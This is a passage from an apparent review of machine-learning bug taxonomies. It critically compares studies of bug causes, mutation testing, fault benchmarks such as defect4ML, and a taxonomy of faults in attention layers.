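A sample with fewer reports from PyTorch projects would have given a much lower figure. Morovati and colleagues also conclude that ML components are more error-prone than the rest of the software, because they take about 10% of development time but account for nearly half of the bugs. But the 10% comes from a general article on software engineering for AI and was not measured in these 40 projects, and in some of them the ML component is probably most of the product.

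### Three classifications of the same bugs

The researchers started with the nine specific root causes that Islam and colleagues had listed, such as API misuse and unaligned tensors. Of the 109 ML bugs, 79 (72.5%) fit none of them.

They then sorted those 79 bugs by the eleven causes that Jia and colleagues had used for bugs inside TensorFlow. Every bug found a place. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages:

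| Cause | Bugs | Share of the 79 | Share inside TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 29 | 36.7% | 9.9% |
| Configuration error | 15 | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| Processing | 12 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Algorithm | 12 | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Concurrency | 8 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Corner case | 2 | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Dimension mismatch | 1 | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Type confusion, inconsistency, referenced types and memory | 0 | 0% | 37.2% |

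The earlier list already had categories for wrong shapes, wrong types and API changes, so the first sorting would have removed most such bugs before the second. The low numbers at the bottom therefore don't mean that these systems were free of shape or type mistakes.

Finally, they sorted the ML bugs into the five top categories of Humbatova and colleagues. Training was the largest, with 52.7%, followed by Tensors and Inputs. Only nine bugs, about 8%, did not fit. They concerned five activities:

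- **Saving and loading a trained model.** In a library for analysing gene activity in single cells, the code that reloaded a model ignored one of the two datasets used to create it.
- **Deployment.** A developer had to change a model's architecture before it could run in the ONNX format.
- **Inference.** The chatbot software Rasa did not use TensorFlow's graph mode when its model made predictions.
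- **Checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, so that training can resume after a crash. One bug concerned the default path for these files when the program also kept a log.
- **Monitoring** a model after deployment.

Some of the nine are debatable. The ONNX problem could go under Model, since the architecture had to change. The 2020 taxonomy also covers at least one loading fault, in which a program tries to restore a model from a file that doesn't exist. The share is also uncertain because there are so few bugs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 15%.

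### Why the tests disagree

Depending on the scheme, the old categories missed most of the bugs, almost none, or none. Much of this difference comes from what each scheme was made to describe.

Islam and colleagues had looked for mistakes in using deep-learning libraries, so the causes they listed are mostly ways of misusing a library. A maintained system also contains a lot of its own code, where developers can put steps in the wrong order without misusing a library. Many of the 79 bugs would have fit the original list's tenth category, "Others", which was for mistakes unrelated to deep learning. A list is too narrow for these systems if nearly three-quarters of the bugs fall under "Others". But most of what it missed was ordinary programming problems, which researchers had known about for decades.

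The causes used by Jia and colleagues fit better because most of them came from ordinary software. Ho and Majdinasab (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Bugs Inside PyTorch*, repeated the TensorFlow study on PyTorch and likewise found that the bugs resembled those in traditional projects more than bugs specific to deep learning. However, bugs fit easily into broad categories, and Morovati and colleagues broadened two of them. They included wrong gradient calculations under "logic error", although "algorithm" seems at least as suitable. They attribute the many configuration errors to ML code's dependence on settings such as hyperparameters, whereas the example from TensorFlow was a build that failed because nobody had set a library path. The first list already covered bad hyperparameters, as incorrect model parameters.

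The five top categories of Humbatova and colleagues mostly name a part of the system or a stage of the work. From the label "Training", a developer learns where to look but not what went wrong. This is why at least 70 of the 79 bugs whose causes were missing from the first list could still go into one of the five categories. For example, if a training loop stopped one step early because of a wrong condition, Humbatova and colleagues would have discarded the bug as generic, but anyone who treats "Training" as a location would include it. The good fit at the top level is therefore only weak evidence that the 92 leaf categories fit, and the 2023 researchers did not test those.

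The choice of projects may also have increased the share of bugs attributed to general causes. Several of the study's examples, including the checkpoint bug, come from PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises PyTorch training code for other developers. It looks like the kind of wrapper that the selection rules were meant to exclude. Bugs in such a library should resemble bugs inside a framework, since its developers write the functions that others call.

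The 2020 taxonomy did worse in a stricter test. In *Comparative analysis of real bugs in open-source Machine Learning projects*, Lai, Simmons and colleagues (2022) published their plan and predictions before collecting data. They expected to find no new categories, because the taxonomy drew on GitHub, Stack Overflow and interviews. In the finished study, *Comparative analysis of real issues in open-source machine learning projects* (2024), three people labelled 30 issues with 18 of the taxonomy's subcategories and agreed no more than expected by chance. The researchers merged subcategories and tried again, but agreement was still weak. Agreement reached a kappa of 0.67 only after they used six broad categories, rewrote the definitions and added a labelling protocol. One person then labelled the remaining issues.

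One of the six categories, "Other", held 37 of 147 issues, or 25%. This is three times the share that Morovati and colleagues left over, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Lai and colleagues also labelled improvements and documentation problems, and defined "Other" to include documentation. But they also closed one of the gaps found in 2023 by redefining Model to include errors during inference. They blame the poor agreement on the taxonomy's origin in material about deep-learning frameworks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Humbatova and colleagues studied projects that use frameworks and excluded bugs inside the frameworks themselves. The overlapping subcategories are a more likely cause.

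### What the fixes were about

To find out why ML bugs took more commits to fix, Morovati and colleagues ran a topic model on the text of the pull requests that fixed them. The method, latent Dirichlet allocation, finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and treats each document as a mixture of these groups, or topics. The computer supplies only the words. The researchers read them, along with the associated issues, and gave each topic a name:

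| Topic | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Requirements and dependencies | 19.3% |
| Training accelerator and model checkpoint | 18.4% |
| Model bugs | 16.7% |
| Test related | 15.8% |
| Scripting bugs | 14.9% |
| Training bugs | 7.9% |
| Documentation | 7.0% |

"Requirements" almost certainly means package requirements here, since the researchers explain the topic by the number of libraries that ML systems rely on.

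A bug's topic records what people wrote about while fixing it, which may be quite different from the mistake they fixed. For example, a developer who corrects a loss function may spend most of the pull request describing a new test, and the fix could then count as "test related" although no test was at fault. The difference can be large. Training bugs are 7.9% by topic, but the same researchers put 52.7% of the ML bugs under Training when they used the 2020 taxonomy.

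The order of the topics could also easily have been different. The percentages fit a total of 114 texts, which would put 22 texts in the largest topic and 21 in the second largest. The researchers chose seven topics because that gave the best coherence score, a measure of how well the words in each topic belong together, but 26 topics scored almost as well (0.630 against 0.633). With 26, the dependency topic might have split into several small ones. The result is a reasonable sign that dependencies came up often in these fixes, but it doesn't establish that they were the most common cause, which is what the study's summary suggests.

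*Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) offers better evidence on that point, because people inspected the bugs themselves. Extrinsic bugs, which originate outside a project's own code, for instance in its environment or a library it uses, made up 40% of 385 bugs from deep-learning systems and 10.65% of 385 bugs from other systems. The two samples come from different datasets, so some of the difference may reflect how each was put together. Still, the difference is large enough to make external causes worth recording in any general scheme.

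### The argument for a wider scheme

Morovati and colleagues want a new taxonomy that covers development, deployment and maintenance. They argue that developers meet new kinds of bugs because ML systems have become more common and more mature, and that even the 2020 taxonomy stops before deployment. They say the two lists of causes also overlooked problems in training models and using them afterwards.

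The old categories do have a gap at deployment. Nine bugs are few, but earlier studies of servers, phones and browsers had already found hundreds of deployment faults. The sample may also understate the problem, because public repositories contain few reports from companies that run a model as a service. But a scheme for deployment problems already existed in the 2020 study by Chen and colleagues. The 2023 paper cites that study for a definition and a sampling method but does not try its categories on the nine bugs. It also uses the cause and symptom categories from Islam and colleagues but not their pipeline stages, which include training and prediction. In 2023, the field mainly lacked a way to use the existing categories together.

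The claim that bugs have changed over time is much weaker. As evidence, Morovati and colleagues point to incorrect functionality, the symptom of 39.4% of their bugs, compared with 12% in the 2019 study. They suggest that the growing use of ML components is the reason. But the 12% is an average for Stack Overflow, whereas all the new bugs come from GitHub. The 2019 study had GitHub figures too:

| Share with incorrect functionality | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
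|---|---|---|
| Caffe | 23% | 8% |
| Keras | 13% | 0% |
| TensorFlow | 7% | 0% |
| Theano | 11% | 59% |
| Torch | 16% | 42% |

The GitHub figures range from 0% to 59%, so they give no stable baseline for measuring a rise. PyTorch projects supplied 83 of the 109 new bugs, and PyTorch's predecessor, Torch, already had 42% in 2019. The similarity between 42% and 39.4% may be a coincidence, since only 16% of the Torch bugs on GitHub caused a crash, compared with about 52% of the new bugs. But the choice of website and framework could easily explain the change from 12% to 39.4%, even if nothing changed over the years.

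Excluding interviews, the share of bugs in the Training category roughly doubled, from 25% in the 2020 taxonomy to 52.7% in the 2023 study. Morovati and colleagues note that their 52.7% is close to the taxonomy's 52.5%, but that older figure includes the interviews. The share may have risen because the 2023 study examined mature systems, while the 2020 mixture included beginners' questions, or because the category was used more loosely.

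The labels for causes were also hard to agree on. When three people labelled the first 20 ML bugs, their kappa was 0.30 for root causes and 0.849 for symptoms. After two meetings they labelled the same 20 again and reached 0.865 for causes. The final figures therefore depend on conventions that this team worked out in discussion, including when to choose "Other". Different conventions are unlikely to overturn the main result. Even if another team had matched a third of the 79 unplaced bugs to causes in the 2019 list, about half of all the ML bugs would still have had no match.

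### How much effort ML bugs take

Morovati and colleagues also compared the work needed to fix ML bugs and other bugs. They paired each ML bug with each other bug and used Cliff's delta, which is the share of pairs in which the ML bug has the higher value, minus the share in which it has the lower one. For commits, the delta was 0.337, so if there were no ties, the ML bug would have needed more commits in about 67% of pairs.

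| Measure | Cliff's delta | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.337 | below 0.001 |
| People working on the fix | 0.272 | below 0.001 |
| Entropy of the changes | 0.204 | 0.008 |
| Lines changed | 0.164 | 0.033 |
| Files changed | 0.133 | 0.080 |
| People discussing the issue | −0.009 | 0.904 |
| Comments on the fix | −0.058 | 0.441 |
| Comments on the issue | −0.072 | 0.347 |
| Comments per person on the issue | −0.131 | 0.086 |
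| Comments per person on the fix | −0.192 | 0.014 |

With ten tests, one or two small p-values could arise by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005, and only the differences in commits and in people working on the fix would pass.

The entropy result needs a different reading from the one in the study. Entropy measures how widely a fix is spread across files:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

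where $p_i$ is the share of the changes made in file $i$. A fix confined to one file has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over four files has an entropy of 2. ML bugs had higher entropy, which Morovati and colleagues take to mean that these bugs are concentrated in specific files. Under the usual definition it means the opposite, that developers had to make changes in more places.

Development teams also seemed more careful with ML bugs. They invited reviewers for 49% of the fixes, compared with 23% for other bugs, and merged 14% without review, compared with 38%. But the researchers found no clear difference in how long issues stayed open, how often they were reopened, or how experienced the people who fixed them were.

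All these comparisons share a weakness. PyTorch projects account for 76% of the ML bugs but only 27% of the others. If those projects ask for more reviews, or split their work into smaller commits, ML bugs will appear to need more of both even if the kind of bug makes no difference. Lai and colleagues avoided this problem by taking equal numbers of ML and other issues from each of 27 projects. Their results look like the reverse:

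| | Morovati and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 109 ML bugs, 119 others | 147 ML issues, 147 others |
| Equal numbers from each project | No | Yes |
| Time to resolve | No clear difference | Longer for ML: median 25 days against 11 |
| Lines changed | More for ML | No clear difference: median 88 against 80 |

The two studies' results on time conflict less than they appear to in the table. On equivalent scales, the effect was 0.06 in the first study and 0.17 in the second. The difference of 0.11 is about as large as its standard error, so both results are compatible with a small delay for ML bugs.

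That delay doesn't necessarily mean ML bugs are harder. Lai and colleagues counted an issue as ML if its title contained one of 280 terms and its fix touched a file that imported TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. These criteria include requests for improvements as well as bugs. They examined 23 ML and 14 non-ML issues that had stayed open for more than 200 days, and found non-critical improvements, code clean-ups and work that needed several pull requests. Some of the extra days may have been spent waiting for someone to take an interest. The researchers suggest that retraining models or gathering missing information accounts for the delay, but they did not measure either.

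They also expected issues with training data and the training process to take longest, since developers in the survey by Humbatova and colleagues had rated them severe and laborious. They found no significant differences between the six categories in time or lines changed. But each category had only 2 to 37 issues, so the study could have missed even fairly large differences.

### Data, Learning and Thinking

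Alannsary (2025), in *A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AIODC)*, built a wider scheme differently, by adapting ODC, IBM's 1992 classification, for AI. He argued that no approach to defect analysis existed specifically for AI systems, but he cited neither the 2018 TensorFlow study nor the 2020 taxonomy.

AIODC changes ODC in three ways. It adds an attribute called "AI", which shows whether a defect concerns data, learning, thinking or none of these. Data, Learning and Thinking are values of this one attribute, although the abstract describes them as three new attributes. AIODC also adds a fifth severity level, "Catastrophic", above ODC's four, for irreversible harm such as a fatal misdiagnosis. Finally, it replaces IBM's list of effects on customers with qualities of AI systems, such as trustworthiness, robustness and explainability.

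Alannsary tested the scheme on 42 Keras bugs from GitHub. They came from defect4ML, a collection of 100 bugs that Morovati and colleagues had published separately. Two people labelled the bugs after a two-hour training session. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.82, and a third person settled disagreements.

| Value | Official meaning | Bugs | What the bugs were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Problems with training or test data | 2 | Wrong tensor shape, missing preprocessing |
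| Learning | Faults in the training process | 18 | Unsuitable batch size, number of epochs, loss function or optimiser |
| Thinking | Faults in inference, logic or decisions | 14 | Wrong layers, network structure or activation functions |
| Not Related | Defects unrelated to AI behaviour | 8 | Deprecated, missing or wrong API calls |

Every bug in the "Thinking" group was a mistake in designing the network, made before training began, although the name suggests faults that arise when a finished model makes decisions. The four values come close to the top categories of the 2020 taxonomy under new names, with Thinking replacing Model and Learning replacing most of Training. Many of the 42 bugs have descriptions that match that taxonomy's leaf categories, such as "suboptimal network structure". The test shows that people can sort bugs into four larger groups when given ready-made descriptions,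 but not that they could do so with a fresh bug report.

The severity ratings are hard to accept. The labellers called 9 of the 42 bugs catastrophic and none low. The scheme reserves the catastrophic level for harm comparable to a risk to life or a serious financial risk, and it rates Keras as a tool of only medium criticality. Yet its example of a catastrophic defect in this setting is a wrong loss function that makes a model diverge permanently. A developer can correct the loss function and retrain the model, though this may be expensive. A wrong loss function might cause catastrophic harm in a medical device, but not in an unfinished experiment. Rating severity therefore requires information about how people use the system, which bug reports for Keras programs rarely contain.

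Alannsary concludes that Learning defects are significantly linked to high severity, but he reports no statistical test. Part of the link comes from the rules, which give a wrong loss function as an example of a catastrophic defect and also count it as a Learning defect. The labellers also used a guide that connected types of defect with the qualities they affect, so the effects on quality were bound to show a consistent pattern. Alannsary also reports that Learning defects mainly waste computing resources and training time, but in his table 10 of the 18 affect accuracy and the other 8 affect "effectiveness", a different quality from efficiency.

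Most importantly, none of the 42 bugs in the test concerned saving, deploying or monitoring a model, the areas that the older schemes had missed. None of the new attribute's values obviously fits such bugs. The checkpoint bug from PyTorch Lightning could be Learning, because it occurs during training, or Not Related, because it concerns a file path. The routing error that sent Claude users' requests to the wrong servers would presumably be Not Related, as would every deprecated function. ODC's original defect types, which AIODC keeps, might separate these cases, since they include interfaces, packaging and documentation. But Alannsary did not report how the 42 bugs were distributed among those types, so his study gives no evidence that the old and new attributes work well together.

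## What mutation testing and bug benchmarks show about the categories

Researchers also use the categories to evaluate tools that test, diagnose or repair deep-learning systems. For this they need working examples of a category, which they build by seeding artificial bugs or reproducing real ones. Trying to build these examples shows how clearly the category is defined.

### From a category to an artificial bug

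In mutation testing, a tool makes a small deliberate change to working software, and the developer checks whether the tests detect it. The changed version is called a mutant, and tests that detect the change "kill" it. For ordinary software, one different output is enough to kill a mutant. Deep learning needs a stricter rule because the same network gives slightly different results each time someone trains it.

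Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, therefore compare many training runs. Their tool turns the category for unsuitable learning rates into a mutation operator as follows:

1. The tool finds the place where the program sets the learning rate and substitutes a lower value.
2. It trains the original program 20 times and the mutant 20 times, and measures the accuracy of all 40 models on the same data.
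3. It calculates a p-value for the difference and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the typical spread among runs.
4. The mutant counts as killed if p is below 0.05 and d is at least 0.5.

Suppose the original averages 99.0% and the mutant 98.8%, with a spread of 0.2 points. Then d is 1, and with 20 runs each the p-value is well below 0.05, so the mutant counts as killed. The tool starts with a learning rate close to zero. If that mutant is killed, the tool tries milder reductions until it finds roughly the smallest one detectable with the data.

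Lowering the learning rate doesn't always cause a detectable fault. In a classifier of handwritten digits, 81% of the settings made a reliable difference, but in a speaker recogniser none did. The mutation operator can only lower the rate, so it misses the faults in this category where the rate is too high.

Earlier mutation operators had little connection with recorded bugs. *DeepMutation* (2018) left it to future work to study how well its operators imitate human mistakes, and only six of the 92 leaf categories in the 2020 taxonomy had a matching operator. For DeepCrime, Humbatova and colleagues derived 35 operators from recorded faults, taking 27 from the 2020 taxonomy, five from the bugs that Islam and colleagues studied and three from those that Zhang and colleagues studied. They implemented 24, which change the training data, hyperparameters, activation functions, regularisation (methods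 that keep a model from memorising its examples), weights, loss function, optimiser or validation.

They left out two large groups of faults. They discarded those that inevitably crash the program, which included most wrong tensor shapes and API mistakes, because any test kills such a mutant, so it can't be used to judge the quality of the test data. They also postponed ten operators that change layers, for instance by removing one, because such a change can force further changes elsewhere in the network.

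The remaining operators distinguished strong test data from weak. Humbatova and colleagues made a test set easier by removing the digit images about which the model was less than fully confident. DeepCrime's mutation score, which measures how many of the detectable mutants a test set kills, fell from 1.00 to 0.12. The score from DeepMutation++, which alters models after training, fell only from 0.059 to 0.051. The researchers give two possible reasons for the difference, that their operators come from real faults and that the changes take effect during training, but the experiment can't separate the two.

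### defect4ML

*Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built defect4ML, the collection from which Alannsary took his 42 Keras bugs. Defect4ML contains 100 real bugs from programs that use TensorFlow or Keras, 62 from GitHub and 38 from Stack Overflow. Each entry includes the faulty and repaired programs, the data, the required libraries and their versions, and a test that triggers the bug. In one entry, a small classifier has the wrong activation function in its last layer, so its loss never falls and its accuracy stays near 66%.

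The researchers checked 1,777 candidates from GitHub and 1,296 from Stack Overflow, and report that only 3.48% and 2.93% were reproducible. These percentages understate how reproducible the bugs are, because the candidates also included conceptual questions, ordinary programming mistakes and programs written for Python versions older than 3.6, all of which the researchers excluded on principle. Still, missing data and version information were major obstacles to reproduction. None of the bugs in the 2020 taxonomy's published dataset met the researchers' criteria.

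Requiring bugs to be reproducible changed the mix of bug types. The table compares defect4ML with the GitHub and Stack Overflow cases in the 2020 taxonomy, and with a later set of 86 bugs that Ahmed and colleagues selected to study artificial bugs. Each of those 86 bugs can have more than one label.

| Top category | 2020 taxonomy, without interviews | defect4ML | Labels in the set of 86 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
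| Model | 29 (19%) | 29 | 55 (36%) |
| Training | 37 (25%) | 36 | 94 (62%) |
| Tensors and Inputs | 53 (36%) | 14 | 1 (1%) |
| API | 20 (13%) | 21 | 1 (1%) |
| GPU Usage | 10 (7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 149 | 100 | 151 |

If GPU faults were as common among the benchmark's bugs as in the taxonomy, a random sample of 100 would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing none. GPU faults are presumably harder to reproduce because they can depend on a particular machine. Tensors and Inputs nearly disappear from the last column because Ahmed and colleagues excluded bugs that cause crashes.

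### Checking 490 benchmark bugs against their sources

A benchmark's bugs are useful as real examples only if they match what happened to the original developers. For *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues examined 490 faults from five benchmarks and set four conditions for realism. They illustrate each with a Stack Overflow case that fails it:

- **The faulty code must match the source.** In one benchmark entry, the network had 3,557 outputs instead of the original nine, and a different loss function.
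- **The fix must match the source.** A digit classifier reached only 10% accuracy because its developer had rescaled the training labels instead of the test data. Correcting this was enough to reach 95%, but the benchmark's fix also changed two activation functions and the batch size.
- **The training data must match the source.** One questioner was predicting the toxicity of chemicals. The benchmark's creators took the handful of target values printed in the post, arranged them in eight columns and used them as the whole dataset.
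- **The training data must be realistic.** One program learned to tell rows of 128 ones from rows of 128 zeros.

In December 2024 the researchers reported that 314 of the 490 faults were eligible and that 58 of these (18.5%) met all four conditions. They waived the two data conditions for faults in tensor shapes, which gave them 165 faults to try to reproduce, and they reproduced 86 (52%). In a revised version dated October 2026, 305 faults were eligible, 47 (15.4%) met all four conditions, and the researchers reproduced 49 of 90 (54%).

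| Benchmark | All conditions met, 2024 | All conditions met, revised | Fix matches source, revised | Average fault types per bug, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 5 of 22 | 4 of 21 | 91% | 1.2 |
| SFData | 16 of 143 | 1 of 142 | 80% | 1.2 |
| defect4ML | 27 of 70 | 29 of 68 | 79% | 2.1 |
| DeepLocalize | 5 of 39 | 11 of 38 | 55% | 2.5 |
| DeepFD | 5 of 40 | 2 of 36 | 39% | 3.2 |
| Total | 58 of 314 | 47 of 305 | 73% | 1.8 |

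TFBugs2018 contains the bugs of Zhang and colleagues, and SFData consists of tensor-shape faults.

The totals are similar, but many of the judgements behind them changed. The number of SFData bugs whose faulty code matched the source fell from 137 in the first version to 50 in the revision. For the first version, two researchers divided the faults between them after a trial, but for the revision both examined every fault. Judging whether a benchmark bug is a faithful copy is evidently about as hard as assigning it to a category.

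A bug can be real and still fail the conditions, so the low percentages don't mean that about 85% of the bugs are invented. The developer with the rows of ones and zeros did have that program and that problem. The first two conditions cover whether the benchmark reproduces a bug correctly, and the fourth covers whether the bug is typical of serious work. In the revised version, 42% of the faults met the first two.

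defect4ML did best in this check, but it still had problems. Jahangirova and colleagues excluded 32 of its 100 entries, including seven with no real difference between the faulty and repaired programs and three duplicates. Of the 29 entries that met all the conditions, they could reproduce 12. In nine others, the repaired version was not significantly better than the faulty one over 20 runs. Morovati and colleagues had usually averaged about ten runs when a bug affected accuracy, and an average can favour the repaired version by luck.

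A few categories dominate the benchmarks. In the 2024 version, wrong activation functions (95), wrong preprocessing (93) and a wrong number of training rounds (74) made up 44% of the 592 fault labels, while 22 fault types appeared only once. In the revision, missing layers replaced a wrong number of training rounds as the third most common fault. All five benchmarks together covered 51 fault types, so at least 41 of the taxonomy's 92 leaves had no example. The programs are also similar. All use Keras or TensorFlow rather than PyTorch, and more than half of the bugs with realistic data involve MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

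The benchmarks also suggest that many bugs don't belong in a single leaf. In the 2024 version, 46% of the faults combined several fault types. But the benchmark's creators may have introduced some of these combinations. In the table, the average number of fault types rises steadily as the share of matching fixes falls. DeepFD, whose creators most often changed things that no answer had suggested, averages 3.2 fault types per bug. Five benchmarks are too few to prove the connection, and shape faults may be easier to fix with one change. A better estimate would count only the changes that the original developer made or accepted.

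### Do artificial bugs behave like real ones?

Mutation testing assumes that tests that catch simple errors will also catch complicated ones. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) warned that such assumptions don't carry over easily to machine learning. In December 2025, Ahmed and colleagues published the first direct comparison of mutants with real deep-learning faults.

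Of the study's 86 bugs, 67 were faults in training programs from DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML. The other 19 came from CleanML, a collection of datasets with problems such as duplicates and missing values. For each bug, the researchers trained the repaired program, the faulty program and many mutants of the repaired one, five times each. DeepCrime made mutants before training, and DeepMutation++ made them after training by changing the model's weights, neurons or layers.

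They then looked at individual test inputs. An input's killing probability is the share of runs in which the repaired model gets it right and the altered model gets it wrong. If this is $m_t$ for the mutant and $f_t$ for the real fault on input $t$, the two measures of realism are

$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, f_t)}{\sum_t m_t} \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, f_t)}{\sum_t \max(m_t, f_t)}$$

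Suppose a mutant has killing probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 on three inputs, and the real fault has 0.8, 0.2 and 1. The coupling is 0.6/0.6 = 1, because every input that exposes the mutant exposes the fault at least as often. The overlap is only 0.6/2 = 0.3, because the fault also causes many errors that the mutant doesn't.

Mutants made before training had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 bugs (65%) and the highest median overlap for 64 (74%), with ties counted in their favour. The differences were statistically significant. However, each of these mutants needs new training runs, and earlier studies estimated that this takes about 60 to 150 times as much computation as altering a finished model.

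Even the more realistic mutants do not closely match real faults. For most operators that act before training, median coupling was above 0.5, but median overlap ranged only from about 0.15 to 0.25. Both measures were lower for the data faults in CleanML, where overlap was always below 0.4. DeepCrime can delete examples or change labels, but it has no operator for missing values or for duplicates that keep their correct labels.

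Part of the advantage in overlap for mutants made before training may come from a setting in DeepMutation++. Ahmed and colleagues kept its default quality threshold of 0.9, which rejects mutants that lose much accuracy. If a real bug makes a model fail on half of the inputs it used to get right, a mutant allowed to fail on only a tenth of them can't overlap with the bug by more than about a fifth. The threshold doesn't limit coupling in the same way, and mutants made before training did better on that measure too.

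Coupling has a different weakness, which is that it seems to partly reflect difficult inputs that any retrained model may get wrong. One of the highest-ranked operators, at about 0.6, removes the validation data, which developers normally use to monitor training rather than to adjust the weights. Yet this operator had no reliable effect on any of the five systems in the DeepCrime experiments. Ahmed and colleagues could have measured the influence of difficult inputs by calculating the same scores for retrained copies of the repaired program, but they report no such comparison.

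The study also doesn't validate the individual categories. Each operator's score is a median over all the bugs it applied to, so the score for lowering the learning rate includes bugs in loss functions and layers. To find out whether an operator represents its category, researchers would have to compare it with real bugs from that category and from other categories.

### Diagnosing the category from a training run

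If a category describes a distinct kind of fault, its faults may leave a recognisable pattern in training. *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) provides data for testing this from 14,227 training runs of 59 corrected Stack Overflow programs. In 9,845 of the runs, one of 27 mutation operators had inserted a fault. Some operators come from DeepCrime, and Jahan added ten for layers. Each run includes 30 measurements per round of training, such as loss, accuracy, gradients and memory use.

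The fault patterns cover seven categories of model and training code. They don't cover faults in the training data, and transformers, the type of network behind language models, are outside the dataset's scope. Jahan trained a standard classifier, a random forest, to name the category of a faulty run, and tested it on programs it had not seen. F1 combines the share of a category's faults that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and 1 is perfect:

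| Category | Example | Faulty runs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Bad initial values | 1,985 | 0.70 |
| Hyperparameters | Bad learning rate | 2,571 | 0.52 |
| Loss | Wrong loss function | 2,148 | 0.52 |
| Regularisation | Dropout set to 1.0 | 254 | 0.46 |
| Layers | Wrong kernel size | 1,335 | 0.38 |
| Optimisation | Different optimiser | 1,240 | 0.08 |
| Activation | Activation function removed | 312 | 0.00 |

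The classifier correctly identified none of the activation faults, although wrong activation functions are the most common fault type in the five benchmarks. It misclassified most of them as optimisation faults. A shortage of examples can't fully explain this, since regularisation had even fewer runs. The score for loss functions may be too high, because different loss functions produce values on different scales. The classifier could therefore recognise a substitution from the size of the loss without learning anything about its effect.

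These are first results from an untuned classifier, so a better method may separate the categories. It would also have to improve at the easier task of deciding whether a run is faulty. The classifier's F1 on that task was 0.825, slightly above the 0.818 it would have scored by calling every run faulty.

Separate categories can still be useful when their bugs look alike in training, because a developer edits different lines to fix an activation function than to fix an optimiser. But a tool that uses only the training curves may have to list both as possible causes.

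Scores for repair tools also depend on where the bugs come from. Jahangirova and colleagues cite an experiment in which repair tools did better on real benchmark bugs than on mutants, because the mutants came from more complex models with larger datasets. Success on the benchmarks may therefore be better evidence that a tool can repair small programs than that it can repair real bugs in general.

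### Bugs that never reach the tools

Dependency and deployment bugs are almost absent from these evaluations. Jahangirova and colleagues removed 18 issues about APIs and framework versions from the Stack Overflow part of TFBugs2018 as unsuitable. Morovati and colleagues chose bugs for defect4ML that fitted the main categories of the 2020 taxonomy. Those categories don't cover faults in serving or monitoring a model, so the benchmark omits them, as does any tool evaluation that relies on it.

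The benchmarks' design adds to the problem. To make each program run, defect4ML supplies the right version of every library, which also keeps most version conflicts out of the benchmark. Yet version problems caused 40 of the 79 failed reproductions in the 2024 version of the realism study and 19 of the 41 in the revision.

Researchers can reasonably leave these bugs out when measuring the quality of test data, but doing so leaves a gap when they evaluate diagnosis tools. Without version conflicts in a benchmark, for example, they can't test whether a tool would have recognised the cause of the mobile developer's shape error that only a TensorFlow upgrade fixed. Researchers could seed such bugs by installing an incompatible library or leaving out a preprocessing step when moving a model to a phone. Each bug would need a controlled environment, and Jahangirova and colleagues already recommend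 containers, which package a program together with its software, to keep old bugs runnable.

The sources of the faults also limit the benchmarks. In the realism study, 84% of the faults came from Stack Overflow, which the 2020 interviewees had already doubted was representative. Posts often lack the full program or the data, so benchmark creators have to supply the missing parts themselves. GitHub often lacks the failed attempts, because developers tend to commit a model only once it works well. Jahangirova and colleagues suggest recording developers while they build models, which would capture those attempts but would be expensive.

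The benchmarks are also ageing. The GitHub search for defect4ML ended in August 2021, and the other four benchmarks appeared between 2018 and 2022. The five benchmarks can therefore show which mistakes people made in small Keras and TensorFlow programs, but not whether AI agents that write training code make the same ones.

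## Schemes for transformers, large-model software and agents, 2025 to 2026

Large language models depend on much more complex software than the small programs in the bug benchmarks. Developers train these models on many processors at once, run them on inference engines, and build agents that use them to carry out tasks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published separate classifications for bugs in each of these areas and in attention, the models' central mechanism.

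### Seven categories for attention

For each token in a text, an attention layer of a language model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Most models run several copies of this calculation, called "heads", in parallel. A mask hides tokens that must not influence the result, such as the words that come after the one the model is predicting, and a positional encoding records the order of the tokens. While the model generates an answer, a KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing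 them.

Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks*, analysed 555 faults from 96 projects. The study also goes by the title *Why Attention Fails*. The researchers searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the forums of Hugging Face for posts from 2021 to 2024 containing words such as "attention" and "transformer". They could place 27.6% of the faults in the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues, and another 20.4% were generic bugs. For the remaining 292, just over half, they created seven categories:

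| Category | Share of the 292 | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 25.0% | The mask hides the wrong tokens or too few | The program applies the mask after softmax instead of before |
| Projections and heads | 21.9% | Queries, keys or values have the wrong shape or starting values | Queries and keys differ in length |
| Kernel selection and integration | 18.5% | A fast low-level routine doesn't suit the hardware or the input | The program silently switches to a slower routine |
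| Score computation | 13.0% | The formula, the normalisation or the number format is wrong | The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is missing |
| Positional encoding | 11.6% | A token gets a wrong or outdated position | The text is longer than any the model saw in training |
| KV cache management | 7.9% | Stored keys and values are out of date or misplaced | One graphics card updates the cache while another uses old values |
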